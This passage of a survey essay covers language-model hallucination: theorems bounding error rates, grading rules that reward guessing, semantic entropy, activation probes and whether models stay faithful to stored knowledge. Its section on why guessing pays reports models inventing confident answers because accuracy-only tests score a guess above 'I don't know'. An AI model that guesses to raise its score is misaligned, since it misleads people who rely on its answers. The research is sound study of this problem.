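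The relation may be weak among good models because they make different kinds of error with a source than from memory. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated statements from the better summarizers and found that 83 misrepresented something in the document, while 17 introduced an outside fact. More than half of those 17 came from one small model, OLMo 7B. A model that attributes a quotation to the wrong person has misread its source, and knowing more about the world wouldn't necessarily help. When a model gives the wrong birthplace from memory, there is no source to misread. However, the data-to-text study by Priyanka and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a recent model, whose errors were all plausible additions. If additions are now the main problem even when a model has a source, the two kinds of error may be more alike in current models than they were in 2024.

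The evidence is limited. The FACTS comparison has only 15 models and a noisy document score, HALoGEN's models are old, and neither includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The results suggest that very weak models do badly both with a source document and from memory, but that among capable models a good score with a source is a poor guide to reliability from memory. In March 2026 the FACTS tests still had different leaders, with GPT-5.2 first on documents and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first from memory. Closed-book results are therefore more useful for choosing a model to answer closed-book questions.

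## Must a model that answers from memory hallucinate?

Schmidtová doubted that anyone can fully solve hallucination and cited *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which Rosen thought did not support her. The paper's theorem covers only one kind of fact and one stage of training, although the title suggests that Schmidtová was right. Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude from the theorem that hallucination is inevitable.

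### Arbitrary facts and calibrated models

The paper's theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One of its examples is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The inequality 572 < 120523 is instead a systematic fact, since a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it.

It is also about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A good predictor is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to writing. They call a model calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements it generates with probability z also have an average probability of z in the kind of text it was trained on. A model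 can be calibrated without knowing much, since one that gives every possible statement the same probability is calibrated too.

Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and no prompt misleads the model. Any remaining hallucination must therefore have a cause other than bad data.

### The lower bound

Their argument has four steps:

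1. The training data are only a sample, so they lack some true statements. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the same source will be one that isn't in the sample.
2. One can estimate the missing mass from the sample itself, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once. Similarly, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, the next bird has about a one-in-five chance of being a new species.
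3. A calibrated model must give unseen statements roughly as much probability as they have in the source, so it can't just repeat its training data.
4. Since the facts are arbitrary, the model can't tell which unseen statements are true. Far more of them are false, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

For at least 99% of training sets, this gives:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

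- The hallucination rate is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n, the number of training documents.
- Miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated, from 0 (perfectly calibrated) to 1.
- The next term compares the number of true statements with the number of false ones of the same kind. It is tiny for lunches, because there are so many lunches that Wilkins didn't eat.
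- The last term allows for error in Turing's estimate and shrinks as the training data grow.

If half of all posts about lunch appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. Kalai and Vempala construct a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate, the share of facts that appear only once, so the minimum for calibrated models in general can't be much higher.

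### A fifth of birthdays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of birthdays, a fifth of which appear once in the training data. The formula above guarantees nothing in this case. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82, which is more than the monofact rate of 0.2. Kalai and colleagues prove a newer version that allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know":

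error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, and δ is a simpler measure of miscalibration. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. For a calibrated model, δ is 0 and the bound is:

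0.2 − 2/364 − 0.015 ≈ 0.18

If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training data mention them, the model will therefore give a wrong date in at least 18% of its answers. With only a million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

The errors this result guarantees are about people missing from the training data. The model may have memorized the birthdays of all 20 million people, whose number only indicates how many others are missing. A real model will probably also fail to retain many of the birthdays that appeared once in the data, but that is a separate problem.

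The bound is less useful for restaurant x. If a price can only be low, medium or high, there are two wrong answers, so the term 2/|E| equals 1 and the theorem does not imply that the model must make any errors. The same is true for country capitals, because they appear many times in the training data and s is therefore 0.

Titles of books and articles are also repeated often, on authors' web pages and in publication indexes, yet models have been notorious for inventing titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

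### Was Rosen right?

Rosen was right about the reference, and he could have gone further, because Schmidtová's tasks were data-to-text generation and summarization, which Kalai and Vempala explicitly leave out. They see no clear statistical argument that a model must hallucinate when it has a source, because anyone who can check the output against the source can filter out the mistakes. In an appendix, they add that a model need not hallucinate when the prompt contains the facts.

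Schmidtová's doubt may still be justified in practice. Filtering out every mistake requires a checker that never misses an unsupported claim, and current checkers often miss plausible ones. But this limitation of existing tools doesn't follow from the theorem.

### Writing a true statement and recognizing one

Kalai and colleagues reach their result by a different route from the 2023 paper. They show that generating valid statements is at least as hard, in a precise sense, as recognizing them. Any language model assigns a probability to each statement, so one can turn it into a classifier:

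1. Make a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random.
2. Label a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Otherwise label it "error".
3. Calculate the share of wrong labels, called the misclassification rate.

The model's error rate when it writes is then related to its misclassification rate:

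error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. To find δ, add up the probabilities that the model gives to all statements above the threshold, do the same with their probabilities in the training distribution, and take the difference. The factor of 2 is there because errors make up only half of the test set. An error above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, but at least 1/|E| to the model's error rate when writing.

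Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below the threshold, so the classifier labels them all as errors. It mislabels the true date, which makes up half of the test set, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and a model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, both about 99.7%.

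The inequality also covers mistakes that aren't caused by missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled out the word and found one. The prompt contained all the information needed, but models process text in chunks such as "EEP", which makes counting letters difficult. In such cases the misclassification rate is high because the model is poor at the task, and a better model can lower it.

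### What if the model says "I don't know"?

A model can avoid all of these errors by declining to answer. Suppose it always responds to the birthday question with "I don't know", although the training data always give a date. The misclassification rate is still 0.5, but the model puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in the training distribution. It is therefore no longer calibrated (δ is 1), and the bound drops below zero.

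Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. Later stages of training optimize for other goals. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Calibration on multiple-choice questions isn't quite the kind in the theorem, but the result illustrates why a theorem about pretrained models doesn't automatically apply to the products people use.

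Kalai and colleagues consider hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Their counterexample to the claim that all models must hallucinate is a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, also states that hallucinations are not inevitable, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

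One could object that a system with a fixed list of answers avoids the problem without solving it. Whether hallucination "can be fully solved" depends on what counts as a solution. If the model only has to avoid stating falsehoods, abstaining is a solution. If it must also answer every question that has an answer, it can't succeed from memory alone, because its training data don't contain every arbitrary fact. Rosen's objection holds under the first requirement, and Schmidtová's doubt is reasonable under the second.

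A calibrated model can represent its uncertainty accurately and still hallucinate when it has to answer. The model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 makes an error only when it has to produce a date. A system could use the same calibrated probabilities to avoid this error by declining to answer whenever the most probable answer had a low probability.

### Does giving up calibration help?

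Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could stop hallucinating just by being miscalibrated. They found that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that does this must also stop generating new statements. They call a model innovative if it assigns nonzero probability to statements outside its training data.

The proof compares K, the largest possible number of facts, with |U|, the number of statements that aren't in the training data. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and at most K of them are, so any unseen statement the model might generate is true with a probability of at most K/|U|. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so K/|U| is tiny, and an innovative model almost certainly has some chance of hallucinating. Das and Srivastava also show that most of the probability an innovative model assigns to new statements probably goes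 to false ones. More training data won't change this as long as the model continues to innovate.

This result is stronger than Kalai and Vempala's, but it depends heavily on assuming that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. This assumption is plausible for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can produce a correct sum that nobody has written down. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination even if the model keeps innovating. A reply of "I don't know" needn't count as innovation, since it can appear in the training data.

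Their experiment is weak evidence about factual errors. They trained very simple models, which choose each word based on the previous few, on 2,350 short customer reviews. They asked people and four language models whether each new text could be a review. The rate of new texts closely tracked the rate of "hallucinations", but a hallucination here was a text that didn't read like a review, so a fluent but false review would not have counted as one.

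According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns found in simulations that hallucination varied with the novelty of the training data in the way Kalai and Vempala's theorem predicts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives hallucination from limited storage space instead of calibration, which could help explain errors about facts a model has seen many times.

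### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models that can abstain still guess because of how researchers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is higher than the zero for abstaining unless p is zero.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score of a guess is:

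p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) The table compares the two rules:

| Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, wrong answer costs 3 | "I don't know" under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | 0 |
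| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for an answer with some invented details. Separate hallucination tests do penalize guessing. On the AA-Omniscience index, for example, guessing raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues think a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing, and they want the main tests to change.

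They also want each question to state its own scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for mistakes and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, tested how scoring affects the case for a simple remedy. A model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if they don't, it abstains. The researchers tried this on 4,326 short factual questions, at first without stating any scoring rule. The table shows the results without and with the remedy, in percent. The share of wrong answers follows from the other two columns:

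| Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 |

GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones per 100 questions. Most users would probably welcome that change, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy for all four models.

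When the prompt stated a penalty of one point, the remedy again improved every model's score. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty, the remedy raised accuracy by one or two points. This comparison is less convincing because the researchers changed the procedure so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

Stating the rule didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no remedy, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize a useful remedy, but it doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers pursuing those scores.

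### Which hallucinations do these results cover?

The *Nature* article cites van Deemter on the difficulty of defining hallucination, then avoids the problem by using mathematics that works for any set of outputs one chooses to call errors. For hallucination, the researchers choose plausible falsehoods. In a March 2026 lecture at MIT, Kalai defined a hallucination simply as false information that a language model outputs, according to notes by Horokh and Rizzo (2026), *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*.

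The other results use slightly different definitions, and a source affects each result differently:

| Result | What counts as a hallucination | If the model has a source |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala's theorem | A statement that isn't among the facts in the training distribution, all of which are true | Doesn't apply |
| Kalai and colleagues' inequality | A plausible falsehood | Applies, but the minimum can be near zero if the model can check its answer against the source |
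| Das and Srivastava's theorem | A statement that the training distribution can't produce, whether or not it is true | Not covered, because the model has no prompt |
| The grading argument | An answer that the test marks as wrong | Applies |

Under Kalai and Vempala's definition, a correct guess at a birthday isn't a hallucination, because the true date belongs to the training distribution even if it is missing from the sample. *HalluLens* would count the guess as a hallucination because its definition requires support in the training data themselves. Kalai and colleagues point out that their lower bound also holds under that definition. They assume that the training data are true, so any false answer lacks support in the data.

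Only the grading argument applies fully to Schmidtová's tasks. If a model's document doesn't contain the answer to a question and the test gives no credit for "unknown", the model gets a better expected score by making up an answer.

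## Can a model be faithful to what it knows?

A model that answers from memory has no source document, but its weights contain information from training. One could treat that information as the source and call a statement accurate if it matches. Of the standards available without a source document, this one is closest to the original idea of faithfulness because it still compares a text with the information the model had to work from.

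*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this kind. It adopts Evans and colleagues' distinction between false answers and answers that don't match the model's own "beliefs", and studies the latter. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) similarly separates honesty from accuracy, and acknowledges that people dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. The definition requires only that the weights contain something that favours one answer over others, so it doesn't depend on settling that dispute.

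The table shows how the definition works for the question of what food x serves:

| Information in the weights | Model's answer | What x serves | True? | Matches the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Italian | Italian | Yes | Yes |
| Italian | Italian | Norwegian | No | Yes |
| Italian | Norwegian | Italian | No | No |
| None | Italian | Italian | Yes | No |
| None | "I don't know" | Italian | No claim about x | Yes |

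This definition counts a falsehood the model learned in training as faithful and a lucky guess as unfaithful. That is little help to a diner who wants Italian food and is sent to a restaurant that serves herring. But the definition does accept "I don't know", because the reply is a correct claim about the weights. If the source were treated as empty, the same reply would be a hallucination.

The difficulty is finding out what the weights contain.

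### Asking the same question again

If a model has stored an answer, it should give the same answer each time, whereas guesses should vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
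3. The program calculates the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability.

In a simpler version, p is the share of answers in the group. Ten answers with the same meaning then give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. High entropy reveals guessing, such as when Farquhar and colleagues asked a model about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

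They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Some of its mistakes came from how answers were grouped. For a question about the launch of a television service, the program put answers with the full date and answers with only the year in separate groups, and so reported uncertainty where there was none.

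Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method can't catch errors that a model learned in training and repeats consistently. Missing them is a serious gap if the goal is true answers, but it may be the right result if the goal is answers that match the weights, because a falsehood that the model repeats every time is probably what it has stored.

### The same measures with a source

Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, on both source-given and closed-book tasks. The source-given task was RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and data descriptions in which people had marked every passage that the source didn't support. The closed-book tasks were the three from *HalluLens*. The researchers used three small models from 2023, two versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the measures:

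| Measure | RAGTruth (source given) | Short questions | Long answers | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Number of tokens in the response | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Semantic density is similar to semantic entropy but uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups. The attention score comes from how the model weights earlier tokens as it generates text.

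When the model was given a source, semantic entropy was slightly worse than chance at detecting hallucinations, and no measure did better than counting the tokens in the response. Longer responses have more room for a mistake. For the larger Llama model, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

One possible reason that uncertainty measures miss unfaithful text is that a model can be certain of something its source doesn't support. If the weights contain the fact that x is vegetarian, the model may add "vegetarian" every time it describes a record of x that doesn't mention it. The addition matches what the model has stored but is unfaithful to the record, and a measure of uncertainty won't detect it because the model is certain.

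The results don't prove this explanation, because the tasks also differ in length. Semantic entropy did little better than chance on long closed-book answers, where there was no source to depart from. The models are also old. Still, a measure chosen on one task may not work on another. When Agnimo and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the task, the rankings of the measures were almost unrelated (a Kendall's tau of about 0.1, where 1 means the same order).

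### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and a false version with 34 in place of 1. They fed the sentences to two models and trained a small neural network, the classifier, to tell true from false using only the activations of one layer. Each time, they tested it on a topic left out of its training, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about that topic.

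Using the best layer, the classifier was right 71% of the time for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When OPT was given a few examples and asked directly whether a sentence was true, its answers were barely better than chance. Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on labels for what is true, though they describe their method as extracting what the model "believes", and Schmidtová cites it in those terms as an inspiration for her own plans. For facts like the atomic number of hydrogen, what is true and what the model has stored are largely the same, so the experiment can't determine which of the two the classifier detects.

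*Inside-Out* (2025) used a similar classifier to compare the knowledge inside three models with the knowledge that shows in their output probabilities. The measured internal knowledge was greater in all three models, by 40% on average. If that is right, judging a model by its answers alone will underestimate what it knows.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what such classifiers detect. They asked two models 12,293 questions about facts from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the model and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A large change meant the answer depended on something the model associated with that name. For example, a model may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. A small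 change meant the answer had little to do with the subject, as when a model names Portland as the birthplace of an obscure person.

For LLaMA-3-8B, error-detection methods had an AUROC of 0.86–0.93 on wrong answers without such an association, but only 0.48–0.69 on wrong answers with one. The internal activity behind "Chicago" closely resembled that behind a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

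Recall is closer than truth to what a definition based on stored knowledge needs, but recalling an association isn't the same as recalling a claim. A model's weights can link Obama strongly to Chicago, where he worked, without containing the claim that he was born there. A detector of recall would accept "Chicago" as his birthplace whether or not the weights also contain the correct one.

### Errors despite knowledge

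The clearest violation of this kind of faithfulness is a wrong answer to a question that the model can answer correctly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each question six times, taking the most probable answer once and sampling with some randomness the other five times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were.

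On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right six times out of six on 66% of questions and never right on 31%, so few fell in between. The researchers then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Models told to be truthful and accurate still got 4–12% of these questions wrong. Llama, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The error rate was 11–24% when the prompt began with three wrong answers to other questions.

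These errors are easier to correct than errors from ignorance. Asking models to be factual despite any problems in the text fixed 9–51% of errors on questions whose answers they knew, depending on the model and prompt, but at most about 3% of errors on other questions. In the 2025 study, Simhi and colleagues added to the models' activations a vector pointing from typical wrong answers towards typical right ones. On TriviaQA, this fixed 13–21% of errors on known questions and 5–7% of errors on unknown ones.

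Both results suggest that the six-answer test detects something real, though the first partly follows from the design. Each model had just answered its known questions correctly six times, so almost any change of prompt might have restored the right answer.

The 2025 study also found that models made 9–43% of their errors on known questions with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Semantic entropy missed some of these errors because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times to one prompt and the right answer six times to another. Agreement among repeated answers is therefore weak evidence of what a model has stored unless the prompt's wording also varies.

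The six-answer test has another weakness as a way to define faithfulness. It compares every answer with the truth, so its "never right" group includes both a model that guesses and a model that has stored a falsehood. By the definition in the table about x, the guess should fail and the stored falsehood should pass.

### Can anyone teach a model to say "I don't know"?

In her 2023 proposal, Schmidtová reports an argument by Yoav Goldberg that supervised training, in which a model learns from example answers, can't teach a model to admit ignorance. The people who write the examples don't know what the model has stored. If they write "I don't know" for a fact it has stored, they teach it to withhold an answer. If they write the correct answer for a fact it lacks, they teach it to answer without any basis.

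Trainers can avoid this by questioning the model before writing the examples. The six-answer test does roughly that, and it has to be repeated for every model. Simhi and colleagues tested their models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and any two models shared only about 64% of the facts that at least one of them knew. Examples written for one model would therefore be wrong for another on many questions.

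Cheang and colleagues trained models on examples of this sort to decline questions they had got wrong while keeping their correct answers. The trained models refused on 82% of errors like "Portland", which have no association behind them, but on only 33% of errors like "Chicago", which come from a misleading association. Goldberg was right that trainers can't see what a model has stored, but they can estimate it well enough to teach abstention where the weights contain little. His argument still has some force where a misleading association resembles knowledge inside the model.

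Some models need less teaching than the argument implies. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) retested questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, varying the wording, the instructions and the amount of randomness. On 36% of these questions, the models never gave a right answer and never expressed doubt. With a single added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, and the share of questions with no right answer but some expression of doubt rose from 2% to 32%. The models could therefore often signal a gap in their knowledge without further training. They might not do so reliably, though, because a question counted as showing doubt if the model expressed it even once under any of the conditions.

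### A reference that changes with the question

The main objection to using a model's knowledge as a reference is that this knowledge may appear under one prompt and not under another, whereas a document contains the same words whatever the question.

The share of a model's errors that fall on questions it could answer depends heavily on the rule for what counts as knowledge. Kim and colleagues count knowledge as accessible if any rephrasing, instruction or setting that adds no hints produces the right answer. By this rule, 62% of their models' errors were on questions the models could answer. By the stricter six-out-of-six rule, the figures for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA under the truthful prompts imply that only about a tenth of its errors were on such questions. The studies used different questions and partly different models, but more answers will always count as known under a rule that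 requires one right answer than under a rule that requires six.

The generous rule can also count lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose a model has no information about x's price and picks low, medium or high at random. If its first answer is wrong, the chance that at least one of ten rephrasings gets a correct answer is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. The chance that it answers correctly six times out of six is 1 in 729. Kim and colleagues used questions with many possible answers, so luck matters much less in their results. Still, Gemma answered the median question in the accessible group correctly in only 17% of the rephrasings, and Llama in 13%.

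Suppose x is Italian, and a model answers "Norwegian" to 25 of 30 rephrasings of the question about x and "Italian" to the other five. By Kim and colleagues' rule, the model has the right answer, so "Norwegian" is an error despite knowledge. But if the most frequent answer shows what the weights contain, "Norwegian" is faithful and "Italian" is not, and we can't tell from the model's behaviour which reading is correct.

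Even two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, use "confabulation" differently. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for wrong answers that no rephrasing corrects.

There are some good replies to the objection. People's knowledge also depends on the question. Kim and colleagues mention a well-known experiment in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Nobody concludes that these people don't know the story. The reference may also become steadier as models improve, since *The MASK Benchmark* found that larger models answer related questions about the same belief more consistently.

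Researchers can also specify before a test what information is available or accessible to the model. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) does this, then judges whether the response was appropriate under that condition. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rephrasings were enough for fairly stable labels, which agreed with the labels from all 30 at a kappa of around 0.8. That is at least as high as the agreement between Maynez and colleagues' annotators about which words an article supported. More rephrasings can still show that a model can access knowledge it seemed to lack, so Kim and colleagues treat their figure for knowledge gaps as an upper limit.

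Fixing the prompts makes the measurement repeatable, but it is still circular, because researchers who establish a model's knowledge from its answers are comparing some of its outputs with others. "Faithful to what it knows" then means little more than "consistent with what it usually answers". Annotators who disagree about a summary, by contrast, can go back to the article, which exists independently of the summary. A model's activations could provide independent evidence of its knowledge, but the classifiers that interpret them have so far learned from labels based on the truth or on the model's answers. Researchers who report that a model was faithful to its knowledge should therefore also report the prompts and rule they used to establish that knowledge.
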